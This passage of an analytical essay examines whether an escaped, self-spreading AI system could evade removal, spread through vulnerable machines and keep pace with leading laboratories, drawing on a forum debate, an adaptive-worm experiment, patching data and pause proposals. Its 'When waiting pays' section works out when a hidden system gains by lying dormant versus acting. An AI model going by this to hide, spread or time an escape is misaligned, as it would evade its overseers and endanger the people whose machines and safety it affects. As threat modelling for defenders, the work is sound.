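Ngo accepted that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, could do all of this, but he doubted that a system of roughly human ability could. He was more worried about the millions of models that companies would deliberately deploy in the meantime, some of them on sensitive work such as developing the next generation of AI.

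Several people disputed the first step. One was only about 60 percent confident that people would hunt down every autonomous AI system. This participant knew of no law against such systems and thought that a system that behaved like a small, honest company might provoke no response. But a system that nobody hunts still has to keep up with the laboratories, so the third step can be true even if the first is false.

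Another participant agreed with much of the objection but pointed out that its third step assumes the laboratories keep advancing. If AI began to look seriously dangerous, people might want the laboratories to slow down, and a hidden system with only a moderate ability to improve itself could then catch up. Suppose such a system starts 10 points behind and gains 6 points a year. If the laboratories gain 14 points a year, it falls another 8 points behind annually. If a slowdown limits them to 2 points a year, it catches up in two and a half years. The participant guessed that having powerful AI systems at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 percent less likely to succeed.

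Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate such a slowdown could also severely restrict escaped systems. He compared them to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to invent something far worse than nuclear weapons. If those two countries had the political will to end their race, they could also deal with North Korea. The participant who had raised the slowdown thought Ngo was probably right, but put the chance at only about 60 percent.

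Removing a hidden system is harder than the comparison with slowing the laboratories suggests. Governments would have to supervise a few companies with enormous data centres to slow the laboratories, but they might have to reach thousands of owners who don't know a hidden system is on their machines to remove it. The Conficker worm survived for years on such machines, even after its makers had lost control of it.

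However, Ngo claimed only that people could restrict such systems, and some of his critics conceded this. One thought the world could deny rogue systems most of the supply of advanced processors but could not easily stop them altogether. Another participant had just rented three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. A system with 24 rented H100s might be hard to eliminate, but it would learn very slowly by the standards of a leading laboratory.

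### The 2026 dispute over worms

The argument resumed in 2026 with *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a new experiment. A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that older worms such as WannaCry relied on particular flaws, so people could stop them by fixing those flaws. The new worm used a language model to work out how to attack each machine. It ran on open-weight models, which it installed on captured machines where it could.

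The worm infected an average of just over 60 percent of a test network in seven days. As a commenter on the post noted, the researchers had made practically every machine in that network vulnerable in some way, and the test included no active monitoring or countermeasures. The main fear in the post was about a later version, whose copies would try to improve themselves each time they replicated. Selection could then act on the whole population, even if no single copy was very capable.

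A critic replied the next day that replicating agents were probably not an existential threat, meaning one that could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Extending Ngo's argument, the critic said that leading companies have better models, more computing power and skilled staff, and that machines able to run the best models are too valuable for their owners to neglect. The critic forecast that rogue agents would never control more than 1 percent of the computing power used to run AI, and would not advance the best models. The critic added that limited outbreaks might help by alerting people to the danger and giving them practice in fighting it.

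The post's author answered that a worm does not need to keep up with the best models, because it only has to be good at breaking in, spreading and avoiding detection, much as a virus can kill people without being able to do anything else. The author added that worms steal their computing power while defenders pay for theirs, though this advantage has limits, as described in the earlier discussion of stolen resources.

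The critic could be right about extinction even if the post's author is right about hospitals, because they were asking different questions. The critic asked whether a hidden system could overtake the leading laboratories or take control of the world, while the post's author asked whether it could do enormous damage by spreading. To take control, the system would have to outpace the best models and everyone who uses them, but it could do widespread damage by staying ahead of only the worst-protected machines.

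But the critic did not concede the second goal, because skill at breaking in depends on the target. A worm that succeeds today may fail once defenders have used leading models to find and fix the flaws it relies on. Others in the discussion doubted that defenders were doing this. A security practitioner estimated that at least two in three companies could not hold out for more than a few weeks against a moderately skilled attacker. The practitioner admitted that the sample was biased, since customers often call when an attack is already under way. The practitioner was more worried about machines still running Windows XP, which dates from 2001, than about newly discovered flaws.

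### How fast the best models improve

To rival the laboratories, a system would have to keep pace with the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A trend line that starts in April 2024 gives about 15 points a year. A system that does not improve for a year therefore falls behind by about 70 to 75 percent of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

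Suppose a hidden system had obtained GPT-5 on the day of its release and never changed its model. It would have started with the highest-scoring model in the world. By June 2026 it would have been 12 points behind Claude Fable 5. By the end of July, more than thirty models in Epoch AI's table scored higher, including Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone could download. The system would have lost none of its abilities, but anyone with a large enough computer could have matched them.

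A system on modest hardware would start further behind the best models. Gemma 4 31B, a slightly larger relative of the model that ran on fifteen television boxes, scored 142.4 in April 2026. The best model had reached that level more than fifteen months earlier. Gemma 3 27B had scored 130.8 in March 2025, so this line of small models gained about 11 points in a year. This single comparison suggests that a system that kept downloading replacements could stay within a year or two of the best models, though each replacement would put its goals at risk.

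The hidden system would find it much harder to keep pace through its own research. Suppose a laboratory uses 100,000 H100s for research. A botnet of two million television boxes has at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, and suppose the hidden system uses half of that to replace lost copies. The laboratory then has 5,000 times as much computing power for research. Even if the pace of research grew only with the cube root of computing power, the laboratory would improve about 17 times as fast. In a year when the laboratory gained 14 points, the hidden system would gain 0.8.

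The cube root is a guess, and a clever system might find more efficient methods. The index also measures general ability on tests, not skill at hiding or breaking into computers. But the gap is so large that Ngo's third step holds under a wide range of assumptions, as long as the laboratories keep their discoveries to themselves. If they publish their methods, or somebody steals them, a hidden system can gain from research it could never have had the resources to do itself.

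### How fast defenders repair known flaws

For a system that wants to spread, the pace that matters is that of ordinary maintenance. The best recent evidence comes from the American telecommunications company Verizon, whose annual breach report for the year to October 2025 covers how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to deal with, up from 11. The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that were fully fixed, and the rest stayed open for longer.

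Security Point Break (2026), a trade site, reports that organisations made about 30 percent more proactive repairs than the year before, 63.7 million in all. But the number of flaws on their machines rose by 78 percent, from 296 million to 527 million, counting a flaw once for each machine that had it. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, repeats Verizon's description of this as "a treadmill picking up speed". Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied some of the data and sells tools for managing flaws, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a similar pattern, in which warnings multiply while productivity in fixing them stagnates.

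All these figures predate the surge in flaws that people found using AI, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. More recently, Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reported a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Moody's and Verizon may not have measured the same thing, so the two figures do not show that repair became half as fast, but neither suggests that it sped up.

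Flaws in software are being found faster. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's finding that the number of newly published flaws doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use 141 flaws in those eight months, about 18 a month, compared with about 11 a month in 2025. Attackers had used only 0.23 percent of the flaws published in 2026, so defenders who can tell which ones matter have far fewer to fix. But they also have less time to fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) cites an estimate that the average time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026.

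Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of the critic's prediction that leading models would make the world's software more secure. Anthropic gave about fifty partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more than ten thousand serious flaws after the first month. Companies that control their own code could fix the flaws quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

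Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, moved more slowly. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report fewer at a time. Anthropic noted that it was early to judge, since developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but concluded that people's capacity to check and repair flaws now limited progress.

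The number of repairs did grow about fourfold. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes a count of 97 fixed flaws of all severities in May. By about September the same dashboard showed 421, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. But the project had found 26,153 possible flaws by then, most of which had not yet reached the people who could fix them. Garrity also found that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 fixes. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained about the data and about Anthropic's refusal to release details. The exact counts deserve little weight, but all of them show that discovery was far ahead of repair.

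Defenders can also respond to attacks once they have begun, but the speed of the response again depends on people. In September 2026, AI agents carried out part of an attack on a Dutch institute that handles reports of software flaws. According to Symantec's analysis, as recounted by Infosecurity Magazine, the attack was detected in 19 minutes, but the response began only 19 hours later and took another nine hours to contain it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may have to release their own AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against self-spreading ones. These could respond within minutes, though they would have to operate on other people's machines. A participant in the 2024 discussion expected organisations to be unwilling to do that.

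For now, defences improve much faster on some machines than on others. Well-maintained browsers and data centres are getting harder to attack, and a hidden system that relied on last year's methods would soon lose access to them. On a computer that nobody maintains, hardly anything changes, so the last premise can hold even for a system that improves very slowly. Such machines may be enough for a system to spread, but they do little to help it catch up with the laboratories.

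### When waiting pays

The difference in pace also affects when a hidden system would do best to act. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of reaching its goal if it tries today. Its learning raises that chance at a rate of 4 percent a week, defenders' improvements lower it at 1 percent a week, and the hazard rate is 2 percent a week. If the system waits a year and is still running, its chance of success will be about 48 percent. It has only a 35 percent chance of still running, so its overall chance if it waits is about 17 percent, compared with 10 percent if it acts today.

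If defenders' improvements lower the system's chance of success at a rate of 3 percent a week, then after a year that chance is only about 17 percent if the system survives, and 6 percent once the risk of not surviving is included. It would have done better to act at once. Waiting improves the system's odds as long as its chance of success, if it survives, grows faster than the hazard rate. At the hazard rate for a typical intrusion in Mandiant's records, 0.35 a week, that chance would have to grow by about 42 percent every week to justify the delay.

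The published arguments are mostly about what such systems could do, not when they should do it, but they imply different answers about timing. The treaty advocates imagined a copy that lies dormant on a private computer. One person who shared their concern thought nobody would have much incentive to look for a system that did no visible harm. If that is right, a dormant system has a very low hazard rate and can wait until there are better models to download.

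*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 post, describes a future in which open-source agents earn enough to cover their own costs and spread so widely that nobody can put them "back in the box". On this view, too, a system gains little by hurrying. A commenter objected that companies with cheaper computing power and established customers could start a new AI worker for less than it costs an independent agent to keep running. Criminal groups would have the same advantage in illegal work. If so, a hidden system that depends on earning money should do what it can early, because its income will shrink as more AI workers enter the market.

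Anthropic's account of Project Glasswing also implies an early deadline. It describes a dangerous interim period, when people find flaws quickly but fix them slowly, and then a period when developers catch most flaws before releasing software. A system that relies on breaking into computers would have its best opportunities during the interim. But if fixes lag for years, the interim could be long enough for a patient system to learn a great deal.

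Replacement can set a firmer deadline than competition does. A system hidden inside a company may know that the company intends to switch to a newer model in ten weeks. Unless the system can move elsewhere or pass on its goal, a plan that takes eleven weeks is useless to it. The world's leading model can change quickly. Between August 2025 and June 2026, seven models in turn took the best score in Epoch AI's table, one about every six weeks. A system built on the leading model would therefore have its greatest advantage over everyone else soon after release, while a system built on an old open-weight model has no such advantage to lose.

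Defenders can make waiting unattractive, but the system may then act sooner. If they raised the hazard rate in the first example from 2 to 4 percent a week, the system would do best to act at once. Its chance of success would fall from 17 to 10 percent, but the attempt would come a year earlier, leaving defenders less time to prepare. A system that did not know its hazard rate might wait when it should have acted, which would be even better for defenders.

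### What a pause would change

In 2026 the slowdown that Ngo and his critics had treated as hypothetical became a serious proposal. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic calling for restraint in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had already paused parts of its development after the attack on Hugging Face.

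These pauses were too small to test the argument. At 14 points a year, a one-month pause across the whole industry would leave the best score just over one point below the trend. OpenAI paused only part of its own work and still released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so a hidden system a year behind would have gained almost nothing.

Ngo's answer is also untested, because it applies to a world that can coordinate. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause that month because, he said, China would not join it. If governments cannot agree to slow a handful of known companies, their failure to remove hidden systems would not be evidence against Ngo. His argument is at risk if governments manage to slow the companies but have neither the authority nor the means to search for hidden systems.

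A long pause in training would help a hidden system trying to match the leading models, because those models would stop improving. If only the leading laboratories paused, developers of open-weight models could mostly catch up within months, and the hidden system could improve by downloading their models. If the pause also covered open-weight models, the system would lose its easiest source of new skill and would have to rely on its own notes, tools and retraining.

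A pause would leave much of the system's situation unchanged. It would not delete weights that people have already downloaded or make a neglected machine any safer. Laboratories would keep their advantage in computing power because they would still own their data centres. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in September about self-sovereign agents. If one were already running outside any company's control, an order to stop training would not affect it.

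The effect on defence depends on what the companies have to stop doing. The critic in the 2026 dispute made an exception for rules that kept companies from deploying their best models, because hidden systems would then face weaker opposition. A pause in training alone need not weaken it, because companies could keep using their existing models to find and repair flaws. Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them, so the companies would have years of work to do even without a better model. The people who fix the software would also have time to catch up, if somebody paid for the extra work.
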